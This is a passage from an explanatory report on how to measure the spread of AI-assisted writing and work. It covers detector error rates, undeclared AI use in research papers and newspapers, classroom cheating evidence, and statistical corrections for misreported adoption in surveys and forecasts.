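Word counts give only a minimum estimate of AI use because the researcher doesn't know how often each word appears in AI-assisted texts. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang et al., 2024) estimates these frequencies from reference texts, some written by people and some by AI, then finds the mixture of the two that best explains the words in a new collection.

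Suppose the reference texts show that "notably" appears in 10% of human abstracts and 40% of AI abstracts. In a new collection of 10,000 abstracts, 16% contain it. If *p* is the share of AI abstracts, then

16% = *p* × 40% + (1 − *p*) × 10%

so *p* = (16 − 10) ÷ (40 − 10) = 20%. The collection must look like this:

| | Contains "notably" | Does not contain it |
|---|---|---|
| AI abstracts (2,000) | 800 | 1,200 |
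| Human abstracts (8,000) | 800 | 7,200 |

With 10,000 abstracts, the 20% estimate has a margin of error of only about 2.4 percentage points. It depends on how often AI and human texts contain the word, so it doesn't require knowing which authors used AI. But an editor who accused every author who wrote "notably" would be wrong half the time and would miss 1,200 of the 2,000 AI abstracts. In practice, mixture models use many words at once, which makes the group estimate more precise, but a single abstract still contains too few of them to determine whether AI wrote it.

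The method depends heavily on the reference texts. If scientists use a different chatbot or prompt, so that only 25% of the AI abstracts they submit contain "notably", the same 16% implies that AI wrote 40% of the collection. Holzwarth and colleagues cite two mixture studies of computer science abstracts from early 2024, which found 18% and 35%.

The first results are now mainly of historical interest. According to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), AI had substantially changed 6.5% to 16.9% of the text in peer reviews at four AI conferences held soon after ChatGPT's release. In *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the method to 1.1 million papers up to September 2024. The estimate for that month was 23% for abstracts in computer science and 9% for those in Nature's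 journals.

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) has since applied the method to the abstracts of 5.2 million papers published in 5,114 journals between January 2021 and June 2025. Its figures imply an AI share of about 17% in early 2025.

### Classifying one document at a time

A classifier is software that learns from examples of human and AI writing and then labels each new document. It makes two kinds of error, just as a survey does. It misses some AI texts, and it flags some human ones, which are called false positives. If the researcher knows both rates,

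AI share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose that a classifier detects 90% of AI texts and flags 10% of a collection. The result depends on how often it flags human texts:

| False-positive rate | AI share of the collection | Flagged texts that people wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.1% | 9% |
| 5% | 5.9% | 47% |

If a detector has a false-positive rate of 1%, the share of authors it flags is close to the true share who used AI. At 5%, the flagged share is nearly double the true share, and almost half of the flagged authors did not use AI.

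Researchers can measure a classifier's false-positive rate by running it on texts from before ChatGPT. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), which publishes ten journals, did this in an audit of its own submissions. *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* (Evanko and Di Natale) reports that the classifier wrongly flagged 0.22% of 18,467 pre-ChatGPT abstracts. In 2024, it flagged 23% of abstracts, 10% of methods sections and 4.8% of peer reviews.

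Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. The classifier flagged five of 5,029 older opinion pieces, or about 0.1%. They then examined 186,507 articles that 1,528 US newspapers published online between June and September 2025. The classifier labelled 5.2% as AI-generated and about 4% as a mixture of human and AI writing, or 9.1% in total. A false positive rate of 0.1% would mean about 170 wrongly flagged articles, which barely affects the total. If the classifier detects 90% of AI articles, the corrected share is 10%.

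The share of newspaper articles flagged varied widely. The classifier flagged 1.7% of articles in newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% in smaller ones. In the *New York Times*, *Wall Street Journal* and *Washington Post*, it flagged opinion pieces over six times as often as news articles, and most of the flagged opinion writers were occasional contributors. Some of the researchers work for Pangram Labs, which makes the classifier. However, GPTZero, a rival product, gave the same label as Pangram's classifier to 88% of 1,000 test articles.

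Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, trained a classifier on peer reviews from 2021 and AI-written imitations. It flagged almost none of the reviews from 2022 and 2023, but 20% of reviews for the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025 and 12% of those for the journal *Nature Communications*. All the imitations came from one AI model, so the classifier may miss reviews by other models.

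Detectors differ much more in how much AI text they catch than in how often they wrongly flag human text. In *Sem-Detect*, Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026) compared several classifiers on peer reviews, setting each to flag 1% of human-written ones. Fast-DetectGPT caught 6% of the fully AI-generated reviews, RADAR 37%, and EditLens 96%. In *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?*, Yu, Luo and Madasu (2025) tested 18 detection methods and also found individual reviews hard to judge. A published rate is therefore almost impossible to interpret if the detector isn't named.

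### Detected and declared AI use

The table compares recent estimates with the share of authors who declared AI use. It includes an analysis by Richard She of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, who used Pangram's classifier to look for AI-written passages in full papers from 13 major biomedical journals.

| Texts | Method | Signs of AI | Declared AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-access biomedical papers, December 2025 (Holzwarth and colleagues) | Word counts | 89% | No figure |
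| Abstracts in 5,114 journals, early 2025 (He and Bu) | Mixture | About 17% | 0.43% of a sample of full papers |
| Full papers in 13 biomedical journals, 2025 (Richard She) | Classifier | 12.4% | No figure |
| Abstracts submitted to AACR journals, January to June 2025 | Classifier | 36% | 9% of submissions |
| ICLR peer reviews, 2025 (Shen and Wang) | Classifier | 20% | No figure |
| *Nature Communications* peer reviews, 2025 (Shen and Wang) | Classifier | 12% | No figure |
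| US newspaper articles, June to September 2025 (Russell and colleagues) | Classifier | 9.1% | 3.5% of 200 flagged articles |

He and Bu calculate that in early 2025 there were about 40 papers with signs of AI for every one that declared it. That ratio is probably too high, because they counted only declarations in the methods and acknowledgements, and many journals ask authors to put them just before the references. More authors declare AI use when journals ask about it at submission. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* (Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues) reports that authors declared AI use for 4.2% of manuscripts submitted to 13 American medical journals in May 2025, up from 1.6% in September 2023. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues) reports a share of 5.7% at 49 British medical journals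 between April and November 2024.

The AACR figures give the best comparison because the detection and disclosure rates both come from submissions to the same journals, which require authors to declare AI use. In the first half of 2025, the classifier flagged 36% of abstracts, but authors declared AI use for only 9% of submissions. Even if every declaration came with a flagged abstract, three quarters of the flagged abstracts had no declaration. Similarly, *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) quotes a report in *Nature* that fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their AI use.

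Journal policies seem to have made little difference. He and Bu found that AI text increased at a similar rate in journals with and without an AI policy. About two thirds of the papers that declared AI use appeared in journals with a policy, but about 70% of all journals had one, so there is no sign that policies encouraged authors to declare it. Only 76 papers contained a declaration, though, and some policies may have been too new to have an effect.

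Researchers are more open about AI use in surveys than in their papers. Holzwarth and colleagues cite a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley in which more than 70% of respondents reported using AI for help with writing. That figure is close to the 77% of biomedical papers from 2025 that showed signs of such help. The survey covered other fields and probably attracted people interested in AI, so dividing one figure by the other would not give a reliable reporting rate.

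### Edited text

The estimates of 77% and 12.4% for biomedical papers from 2025 are hard to compare because they cover different journals and define AI use differently. The first is based on word counts, which pick up light editing. For the second, Richard She counted papers with at least one passage that the classifier labeled AI-written. A scientist who writes a paper and asks a chatbot to improve the English could easily count as an AI user in the first study but not in the second.

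Mixture models are ambiguous in a similar way. In the earlier example, "notably" appeared in 16% of abstracts, which implied that AI had written 20% of them. The word could also appear in 16% of abstracts if a chatbot had lightly edited *every* abstract and added it to a few. The model would still estimate 20%, although all of the authors had used AI.

Classifiers that try to separate editing from writing can disagree sharply. EditLens estimates how much AI has changed a text. Sem-Detect, the classifier that Duarte and colleagues built, also compares the points in a review with those in AI-written reviews of the same paper, because different AI models tend to make the same points. The two gave these results for the same ICLR reviews from 2026:

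| Label | EditLens | Sem-Detect |
|---|---|---|
| Fully AI-generated | 24% | 5% |
| Human, refined with AI | 32% | 61% |
| Human | 44% | 34% |

The two classifiers give similar estimates of how many reviews involved AI (56% and 66%), but EditLens labels almost five times as many fully AI-generated as the other does. A conference that lets reviewers polish their wording with AI but not delegate their judgement needs to know how many reviews were fully AI-generated. Nobody knows which classifier is closer to the truth, because the reviewers did not say how they had written their reviews.

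Authors can also remove the traces. As The Scholarly Kitchen noted, some pay editors to do so, and anyone can delete telltale words such as "delves". All three methods are therefore likely to miss the most carefully concealed AI use.

### Non-native writers and changing vocabulary

Papers from countries where most people aren't native English speakers show far more signs of AI. Holzwarth and colleagues put the share of papers with such signs in 2025 at 72% for those countries and 37% for mainly English-speaking ones. Non-native speakers have an obvious reason to use AI more, but Kobak and colleagues suggest that native speakers may simply be better at noticing and removing unnatural words.

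The word counts compare each group with its own earlier papers, so a style that was common before ChatGPT doesn't count as a sign of AI. A classifier that applies the same standard to everyone doesn't make this correction. He and Bu warn that detection methods may mistake the language of non-native authors, or the formulaic style of some technical fields, for AI writing. Suppose a classifier flags 10% of the papers by each group, but its false-positive rate is 1% for native speakers and 5% for non-native speakers. The true AI shares would be 10.1% and 5.9%, as in the earlier table, so the groups would look equal even though native speakers used AI more. Nearly half of the flagged non-native speakers would have written their papers without AI.

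People who read a lot of AI writing may also start to use words typical of it themselves, and Holzwarth and colleagues cite some evidence of this in speech. A small change of this kind could have a large effect on the estimated AI share. One set of marker words appeared in 83% of papers in 2022 and 95% in 2025. If that figure would have stayed at 83% without AI editing, the formula gives an AI share of 71% (0.12 ÷ 0.17). If people writing without AI had picked up enough of these words to raise it to 90%, the AI share would be only 50% (0.05 ÷ 0.10).

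Holzwarth and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and recovered the true share to within two percentage points. But in the simulation they assumed they knew exactly how people would write without AI, so the test doesn't address this problem. They think changes in human vocabulary are smaller and slower than the effect of AI editing, which seems right for 2023 and less certain with each year since. Some authors also avoid words that have become known as signs of AI, which pushes the estimate down.

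A classifier's false-positive rate measured on texts from 2021 could understate the rate for people writing today. Researchers could check this by collecting new texts from people who write under supervision without AI.

### Exam scores

Comparing students' results with and without supervision also helps reveal AI use. Roberto Serrano, an economist at Brown University, normally holds exams in person for his welfare economics course. In spring 2026, he let students take a closed-book midterm at home to ease the pressure on them after a shooting the previous December. The Brown Daily Herald's *After AI cheating concerns, economics professors see in-person exams as a path* (2026) reports that 40 of the 86 students scored 100%. The average was 96%, according to Duke Kunshan University's *AI × Learning* (2026), compared with 65% to 80% in earlier years, although Serrano considered this exam harder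 than usual. He then held the final in person, and the average was 48.6%, the lowest he had ever recorded.

Students can cheat at home without AI, by looking at their notes or asking a friend. They may also have had more time and less stress there, and the final may have been harder or covered more material. But some answers point to chatbots, because many students used the same convoluted proof that ChatGPT produced when Serrano gave it the questions, instead of a more obvious one, according to The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent*.

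The students who left before the final provide further evidence. Fortune (2026) reports that 22 of the 27 students who dropped the course or decided not to sit the exam had scored 100% on the midterm. So 55% of the students with perfect scores left, compared with 11% of the rest (5 of 46). Students who earned full marks honestly rarely have a reason to avoid the next exam.

Together, these findings are strong evidence of widespread cheating, probably with AI, but they don't show how many students cheated. The low average in the final could reflect both copying in the midterm and a failure to learn during the term. The findings also come from one course, which made the news because its results were so extreme.

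### Grades in courses where AI can help

Igor Chirikov, who also led the survey of cheating at 20 American universities, conducted a broader study. *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation* (Chirikov, 2026) analyses more than 500,000 grades from a large research university in Texas between 2018 and 2025. It compares how grades changed in courses with many tasks that AI can do, such as writing and coding, with how they changed in other courses. Any general trend towards higher grades should affect both groups, so the comparison cancels it out.

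*Grade inflation much higher in 'AI-exposed' degrees* (Groves, 2026) reports that the share of A grades in the courses most exposed to AI has risen by 13 percentage points, or 30%, since 2022. Grades stayed flat in courses where AI is little help, such as sculpture and laboratory work, according to *The ChatGPT era prompts a boom in A-graded coursework* (Axios, 2026).

Chirikov does not think the extra A grades can be fully explained by students learning more with AI's help or by strong students moving into these courses. The Decoder's *AI is inflating student grades and the effect points to outsourced work* reports that grades for oral presentations did not change, and that the increase was confined to the top of the scale: the share of students with at least an A or A-minus rose sharply, while the share with at least a B-plus, or any lower grade down to C-minus, barely moved.

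That pattern is hard to reconcile with Chirikov's remark to Axios that "we have a C student who is now an A student". If many students had jumped from C to A, the share with at least a B would have risen too. Most of the extra A grades therefore probably went to students who would otherwise have got a B-plus. Teachers of writing and coding may also have become more lenient, or changed their assignments, at about the time ChatGPT arrived.

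Grades can't show how many students used AI. A 13-point rise could come from a few students who gained a lot from AI or from many who gained a little. Some teachers also allowed students to use it, so some of the use may not have been concealed.

### AI-written survey answers

AI also leaves traces in the surveys researchers use to measure it. Zhang, Xu and Alvero found that 34% of people in one online panel said they had used AI to help answer open-ended survey questions. That is three times the share who admitted AI help when Sehgal and colleagues asked people on Prolific.

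Someone who has a chatbot fill in a whole questionnaire is using AI, but the chatbot may tick "no" when asked about AI use. In a list experiment, it may pick a plausible number unrelated to the person's life. Word counts and classifiers can't identify these answers because a ticked box contains no writing style to analyse. Researchers can record copying and pasting, as Xu and Malkin did, but that won't catch software that completes the form by itself.

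Deleting respondents whose written answers look like AI's introduces a new error into a survey of AI use. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 respondents use AI, and the researcher removes 100 of them because a chatbot wrote their comments. Only 400 of the remaining 900 are users, so the share of users in the sample falls from 50% to 44%, even if everyone reports their use honestly. It is safer to keep these respondents, count them as AI users whatever they answered, and report the adoption rate with and without that change.

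## Correcting a reported adoption rate and forecasting from it

Researchers who have estimates of the reporting rate *s* and the false-claim rate *f*, for example from matching survey answers to usage logs, can work back from the reported share to the true share. The formula *r* = *p·s* + (1 − *p*)·*f* is the same as *r* = *f* + *p*·(*s* − *f*). Rearranging it gives

*p* = (*r* − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

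Suppose 41% of employees at each of two companies say they use AI. At the first, using AI is slightly embarrassing, so *s* is 80% and *f* is 2%. The true share is (41 − 2) ÷ (80 − 2) = 50%. At the second, managers expect everyone to use AI, so *s* is 95% and *f* is 10%. The true share is (41 − 10) ÷ (95 − 10), or about 36.5%. The same survey result is nine percentage points too low at the first company and about 4.5 too high at the second. Applying the first company's correction to the second would give an estimate of 50% and nearly triple the error.

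### Choosing a range

The table shows the true share for a reported share of 41% under different assumptions.

| | *f* = 0% | *f* = 2% | *f* = 5% | *f* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s* = 70% | 59% | 57% | 55% | 52% |
| *s* = 80% | 51% | 50% | 48% | 44% |
| *s* = 90% | 46% | 44% | 42% | 39% |
| *s* = 100% | 41% | 40% | 38% | 34% |

A researcher should publish the range that the evidence supports, along with the uncorrected figure. Different evidence supports different values of *s* and *f*:

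| Assumption | Evidence that could support it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| *s* near 100% | A list experiment gives the same figure as the direct question | People who forgot their AI use are missing from both |
| *s* about 90% | The US test of question order, for surveys that first ask whether people have heard of generative AI | It measures the effect of question order, not of embarrassment |
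| *s* about 80% | Sehgal and colleagues' results on Prolific (11.3% asked directly, 14.2% in the list experiment) | The difference could be due to chance |
| *s* about 67% | The Chicago students' 60% for themselves and 90% for their peers | Students may overestimate their peers' use |
| *f* of 0 to 3% | Few people claim to use an invented tool | People may exaggerate only about tools they have heard of |
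| *f* of 10% or more | People report more AI use for themselves than for their colleagues, where managers promote AI | People may underestimate their colleagues' use |

For an anonymous survey about ordinary AI use at work, a reporting rate of 80% to 100% and a false-claim rate of 0% to 5% seem reasonable. With those limits, if the reported share is 41%, the true share is between 38% and 51%. The range includes 41% because the evidence doesn't show whether the reported share is too high or too low.

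A value of *s* from one setting can be badly wrong in another. In Vietnam, only about 40% of students who had cheated with ChatGPT seemed to admit it. If workers were equally secretive about ordinary AI use, a reported share of 41% would imply an impossible adoption rate of 102.5% (41% ÷ 0.40).

An employer can narrow the range by matching its own staff's answers to logs, but the corrected figure is still less precise than the original. In a survey of 1,000 people, a reported share of 41% has a margin of error of about three points. Correcting it with *s* = 80% and *f* = 2% raises the margin to about four points, even if both rates are exactly right. If the rates are estimated from logs for 500 users and 500 non-users, the margin is about 4.6 points, and with 50 of each it is about 8.5 points.

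The precision needed for each rate depends on how common AI use is. When half of people use AI, a one-point error in *s* affects the result as much as a one-point error in *f*. When one person in ten uses AI, an error in *f* affects the result nine times as much as an equal error in *s*, because there are nine non-users for every user.

### Comparing groups

Differences in reported AI use between groups can come from unequal honesty as well as unequal use. Suppose that 45% of one group and 33% of another say they use AI, and that no non-users claim to. If 90% of users in the first group and 70% in the second report their use, the true shares are 50% (45 ÷ 0.90) and about 47% (33 ÷ 0.70), which shrinks the gap from 12 points to about three.

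Concealment could affect the measured gap between men and women if one group hides its AI use more than the other. Ethier (2026), in *Harvard Research*, describes a study by Cranney, Delecourt and Koning that combined 76 sources from more than 100 countries. Among about 319,000 people, 47.8% of men and 39.3% of women used generative AI. If 90% of male users reported their use, the figure for female users would have to be 74% for concealment to explain the whole gap. Nobody appears to have measured the two rates separately.

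Women may have more reason to hide their AI use in some workplaces. In one experiment, software engineers lowered their ratings of a woman's competence more than a man's for using AI, although most experiments found no such difference. Lean In, an organisation that campaigns for women at work, found that men were nearly 30% more likely than women to be praised for using AI at work, which could encourage men to exaggerate their use.

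Other evidence suggests that much of the gap is real. Cranney and colleagues also examined web traffic to the ten most visited AI tools, which doesn't depend on what people admit, and found that women spent less time on them. But time spent is different from the share of people who use AI, so the traffic data can't show how accurate the 47.8% and 39.3% figures are.

The gender gap in reported use also varies in ways that concealment alone doesn't easily explain. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) reports on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults. Equal shares of men and women (44%) said they used ChatGPT, but 22% of men and 13% of women said they used Microsoft's Copilot. A woman who is ashamed of using AI has little reason to admit to using ChatGPT but hide that she uses Copilot. Among employed people, 40% of men and 35% of women said they used chatbots for work, which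 could reflect differences in their jobs as well as in how honestly they answered.

*Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) offers another explanation for the gender gap in reported AI use, based on UK survey data from 2023 and 2024. Women who worried about generative AI's effects on mental health, the environment, privacy or jobs reported less use of it, and the gap between men and women was wider among people with these concerns. Such worries could lead people to avoid AI, but they could also make users reluctant to admit using it, and a survey based on self-reports can't separate the two. Concealment may therefore widen the reported gap, but it probably doesn't account for most of it.

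Changes in the gap between men and women are also hard to interpret. In Pew's 2024 survey, 39% of men and 28% of women said they had used a chatbot, compared with 50% and 47% in 2026. But in 2024 Pew asked only people who had heard at least a little about chatbots. If women were more likely than men to say they had heard nothing about them, that restriction may explain some of the 11-point gap in 2024.

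### Trends when stigma changes

If the reporting rate stays the same and non-users don't claim to use AI, a survey understates the level of AI use but measures its percentage growth correctly. If the reporting rate rises as stigma fades, some of the reported growth comes from users becoming more willing to disclose their use. Suppose the true share goes from 50% to 55% to 60% over three years, while the reporting rate goes from 70% to 80% to 90%. The reported share then goes from 35% to 44% to 54%, a relative increase of 54%, compared with a true increase of 20%.

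Something similar may have happened in the United States. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, reports that the share of employed adults who said they used generative AI for work rose from 31.0% in November 2024 to 40.7% a year later. The table shows this series corrected under two assumptions, both of which suppose that nobody falsely claims to use AI.

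| Survey | Reported share | True share if *s* is always 80% | True share if *s* rises from 80% to 90% by November 2025, then stays there |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 31.0% | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| November 2025 | 40.7% | 50.9% | 45.2% |
| May 2026 | 45.2% | 56.5% | 50.2% |
| August 2026 | 40.5% | 50.6% | 45.0% |

In the year to November 2025, the reported share rose by 9.7 points. If the reporting rate rose from 80% to 90% over that year, the true increase was about 6.5 points. If it stayed at 80%, the true increase was about 12.1 points. True adoption would have been flat only if the reporting rate had risen by almost a third in a year, for example from 70% to 92%. That seems unlikely, so falling stigma might explain part of the reported increase but not all of it.

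In FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, the share of workers who had used generative AI for work in the previous week rose by 39% between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, from 28.2% to 39.2%, while the share reporting any use rose by 36%. The growth therefore didn't come mainly from people who rarely use AI starting to count themselves as users.

Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* then shows the share falling 4.7 points in three months, to 40.5% in August 2026, without giving a reason. Each survey has about 4,500 respondents, of whom roughly 3,300 have jobs, so chance could easily explain a change of up to about 2.4 points, but this fall was larger. The time of year doesn't seem to be the cause either, since the August figures in 2024 and 2025 were not unusually low.

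If the true share didn't change and 90% of users reported their use in May, the reporting rate must have fallen to about 81% by August. Workers could have become warier, perhaps because of news about job losses, but other surveys give little sign of it. The share of adults who use generative AI for any purpose barely moved. It was 61.8% in May, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, and 60.8% in August. Gallup found that half of employees used AI at work in February, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*, and that 53% did in the third quarter, according to Kemp's (2026) *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*. A peculiarity of the August sample therefore seems more likely than a real fall or a sudden return of stigma, but only later surveys can settle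 the question.

Surveys of frequent use show an even faster change, in the opposite direction. Edelman, in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, reports that the share of US adults who used AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. Fading stigma could explain the whole rise only if the share of these frequent users who admit to it had more than doubled in five months. But in February, 27% of men and 20% of women had already told Pew that they used chatbots daily. The two surveys disagree so much about the starting level that a forecaster shouldn't rely on either one's growth rate without a second measurement.

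Researchers can test whether a bias is stable before they correct a whole series for it. When Bick and colleagues discovered the effect of question order in August 2025, they had to decide whether to correct their 2024 surveys by the same amount. Under the old order, the share of people who said they had heard of generative AI was 79.4% in August 2024 and 79.6% a year later, so they assumed that the effect had not changed. Concealment needs a similar check, such as matching a sample of survey answers to usage logs every year.

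A survey that follows the same people over time could also help. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026) proposes adding AI questions to a US study that will interview young people repeatedly from 2027. If the study later asked when each person had started using AI, researchers could count how many gave a date before an interview in which they had denied using it. Some of those people would have misremembered the date, but a large number of such cases would suggest earlier concealment.

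### The S-shaped curve

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve. Adoption is slow at first, speeds up as people learn from those who already use the technology, and slows again when few potential users are left. Forecasters usually describe this with a logistic curve:

*p*(*t*) = *K* ÷ (1 + e^(−*b*(*t* − *m*)))

Here *K* is the ceiling, the share of people who will eventually use the technology, *b* sets the speed of adoption, and *m* is the date when adoption reaches half of the ceiling. On this curve, the ratio of current adopters to future adopters grows by the same percentage every year.

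Suppose that 60% of workers will eventually use AI, and that 40% do now. The ratio of current users to those who have yet to start is 40 to 20, or 2. If it grows by 50% a year, it will be 3 next year (45 to 15) and 4.5 the year after (49.1 to 10.9). The table shows the ceiling that a forecaster would estimate by fitting the curve to three years of data.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Estimated ceiling |
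|---|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 40.0% | 45.0% | 49.1% | 60% |
| Reported share, *s* always 80% | 32.0% | 36.0% | 39.3% | 48% |
| Reported share, *s* rising from 70% to 80% to 90% | 28.0% | 36.0% | 44.2% | 76% |

If the reporting rate is constant, the estimated ceiling is a fifth too low, but the estimated speed and midpoint are right. If the reporting rate rises, the increase hides the slowdown in true adoption. The forecaster then expects 76% of workers to use AI eventually, although only 60% ever will. Five years after the last survey, the forecast is 70% and the true share is 58%.

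The error can also affect the estimated speed of adoption. If the forecaster knew that the ceiling was 60% and fitted only the rest of the curve, the ratio would seem to grow by 79% a year instead of 50%. Growing stigma has the opposite effect and can make adoption seem to reach its ceiling too early. A constant false-claim rate raises the bottom of the curve more than the top, so AI seems to have started spreading earlier, and to have spread more slowly, than it did.

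The US worker series is too short for a reliable estimate of the ceiling, even without misreporting. The reported share rose from 31.0% in November 2024 to 37.4% in August 2025 and 45.2% in May 2026. It grew by about a fifth in each nine-month period, so there was no slowdown from which to estimate a ceiling. Adding the 40.5% reported in August 2026 could make it look as if AI use at work has already peaked.

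### Forecasts that rely on self-reports

Some published forecasts are based on firms' stated plans rather than a curve. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that about 18% of US firms used AI in April 2026 and that firms' own expectations implied a rise to about 22% by the autumn. Both figures are based on self-reports.

Firms' plans have not always matched the AI use they later reported. Their expectations at the start of 2025 matched the rate they reported that June. But according to Allen, more than 20% expected at the end of 2025 to be using AI in the first half of 2026, and in April only about 18% reported using it. The Census Bureau had changed the survey's wording before it collected either figure, so the change doesn't explain the shortfall. Some firms may have been too optimistic, and others may have adopted AI without the survey respondent knowing.

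Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over three years, and to cut employment by 0.7%. Employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. These forecasts depend on what people believe about current AI use. An executive who doesn't know that staff already save time with chatbots may forecast a gain that has already happened.

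Comparisons with older technologies also depend on self-reports. According to Harvard University, generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time that personal computers took. If workers are more likely to hide chatbot use than they were to hide computer use, AI has spread faster than this comparison suggests. If false claims of use are more common for AI than they were for computers, the difference in speed is smaller.

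### Total time saved

Economists often estimate the total time that AI saves by multiplying the share of workers who use it by the average time users save. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 45.2% of US workers used generative AI in May 2026, and that the time they saved came to 2.2% of all working hours. If users work average hours, they save an average of about 4.9% of their working time, or roughly two hours in a 40-hour week.

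People who deny using AI don't report any savings, so the estimate leaves out whatever time they save. Including it gives

total time saved = number of workers × *p* × [*s* × hours per open user + (1 − *s*) × hours per hidden user]

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 employees use AI, that 400 of them say so, and that those 400 save two hours a week each. The survey finds 800 hours saved. The true total depends on the other 100:

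| Hours saved by each hidden user | True total per week | Share of all working hours | How far the survey's 800 hours falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 2.25% | 11% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 2.5% | 20% |
| 4 | 1,200 | 3.0% | 33% |

Correcting only the number of users gives 1,000 hours (500 × 2), which is right if hidden users save as much as open ones. If hidden users save twice as much, the corrected total is still 200 hours too low.

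With a reporting rate of 80%, the US estimate of time saved in May would rise from 2.2% of working hours to about 2.5% if hidden users each save half as much time as open users, and to 3.3% if they save twice as much. Hidden users could save more because employees who save the most time may have the strongest reason to keep quiet, since they risk extra work or losing their job. But hidden users could also save less. In Germany, people used AI tools less often when their employer had not introduced them, and many hidden users probably use such tools.

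False claims of AI use add nonexistent savings to the survey total. If the company promotes AI, 475 of its 500 users and 50 of its 500 non-users might say they use it. If each of them claims to save two hours, the survey total would be 1,050 hours instead of the true 1,000. Honest users can also misjudge or understate how much time they save.

The time saved by AI does not necessarily fall in proportion to the number of users. In August, the share of workers who reported using AI fell by about a tenth, from 45.2% to 40.5%, but the time saved fell only from 2.2% to 2.1% of working hours. If the people who no longer counted as users had saved as much time as the remaining users, it would have fallen to about 2.0%. Light users may therefore make up much of the difference in reported use between the two surveys.

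New questions about time saved will also miss people who conceal their AI use if they go only to people who say they use it. The Foundation for American Innovation suggests asking those who say they use AI how many extra hours a week they would need to do the same work without it. The highest answer is "4 or more hours", so someone who saves ten hours would look the same as someone who saves four. CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* describes estimates of the time saved on individual tasks, which the Census Bureau also collected from workers who say they use AI.

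### Checking against user totals and spending

AI companies' user totals can put an upper limit on the reporting rate. Suppose a country has 10 million adults and 40% of them say they use AI. One company counts 6 million active accounts there. After removing duplicates, children and foreign visitors, it estimates that 4.8 million of the country's adults use its product. At least 48% of adults therefore use AI, and the true share is higher because some people use only rival products. If no non-users claim to use AI, the reporting rate is at most 83% (40 ÷ 48).

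The adjustments are difficult in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that companies define their usage data differently and often don't give researchers access to it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) covers only individual plans, so it leaves out people who use ChatGPT through an employer's account. Its figures also can't be added to another company's total without counting some people twice.

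A total also doesn't show how many people use AI for work. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports that work fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of requests on consumer ChatGPT plans. Even so, the number of work requests rose if total requests grew by more than 60%. Some workers may also have moved to company accounts, which the data would not include.

Web traffic data cover several AI companies at once. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, an analysis for the OECD, uses web traffic data from Similarweb to compare countries and demographic groups. These data don't depend on people admitting that they use AI, but one person can visit a site on several devices, and website visits miss some use of AI in phone apps and office software.

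Spending data also avoid self-reports, but they measure purchases, not use. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026, compared with the 18% that told the Census Bureau in April that they used AI. The payment data appear to come from Ramp, which provides company cards and expense software, and its customers may be keener on new technology than the average firm. A business can also pay for licences that nobody uses. Company payments leave out free chatbots and subscriptions that workers buy themselves, and employees who hide their AI use are especially likely to rely on these.

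User totals, traffic and spending are more useful for checking a trend than for correcting the reported rate at a single point in time. If the share of people who say they use AI jumps while all three stay flat, people have probably become more willing to report it. If all four rise together, most of the growth is probably real, although new users and heavier use by existing ones can look the same in traffic and spending data.

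## Estimating AI's effect on work when some users are hidden

Economists often study whether AI makes people more productive by comparing workers who say they use it with workers who say they don't. Users who deny using AI are counted as non-users in this comparison, and correcting the overall adoption rate doesn't move them to the right group.

Suppose that AI lets a worker finish 110 tasks a month instead of 100. At the company from the earlier examples, 500 of 1,000 employees use AI, 400 of them say so, and ten non-users falsely claim to use it:

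| Answer | Users | Non-users | Average tasks a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says "yes" | 400 | 10 | 109.8 |
| Says "no" | 100 | 490 | 101.7 |

The measured gap is 8.1 tasks, although AI adds ten. Users make up 98% of the employees who say "yes", so AI raises that group's average by 98% of ten tasks. But users also make up 17% of the employees who say "no", so AI raises that average too. In general,

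measured gap = true effect × (share of users among people who say "yes" − share of users among people who say "no")

The comparison keeps 81% of the true effect (98% − 17%).

At a second company, 700 of 1,000 employees use AI, 420 of them say so, and nobody falsely claims to. The reported share is 42%, almost the same as the first company's 41%. But 280 of the 580 employees who say "no" (48%) are users, so comparing them with those who say "yes" shows a gain of 5.2 tasks, only 52% of the actual effect. Two studies could therefore report the same adoption rate and very different benefits, even though AI helped each user equally.

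With the symbols used earlier, the formula becomes

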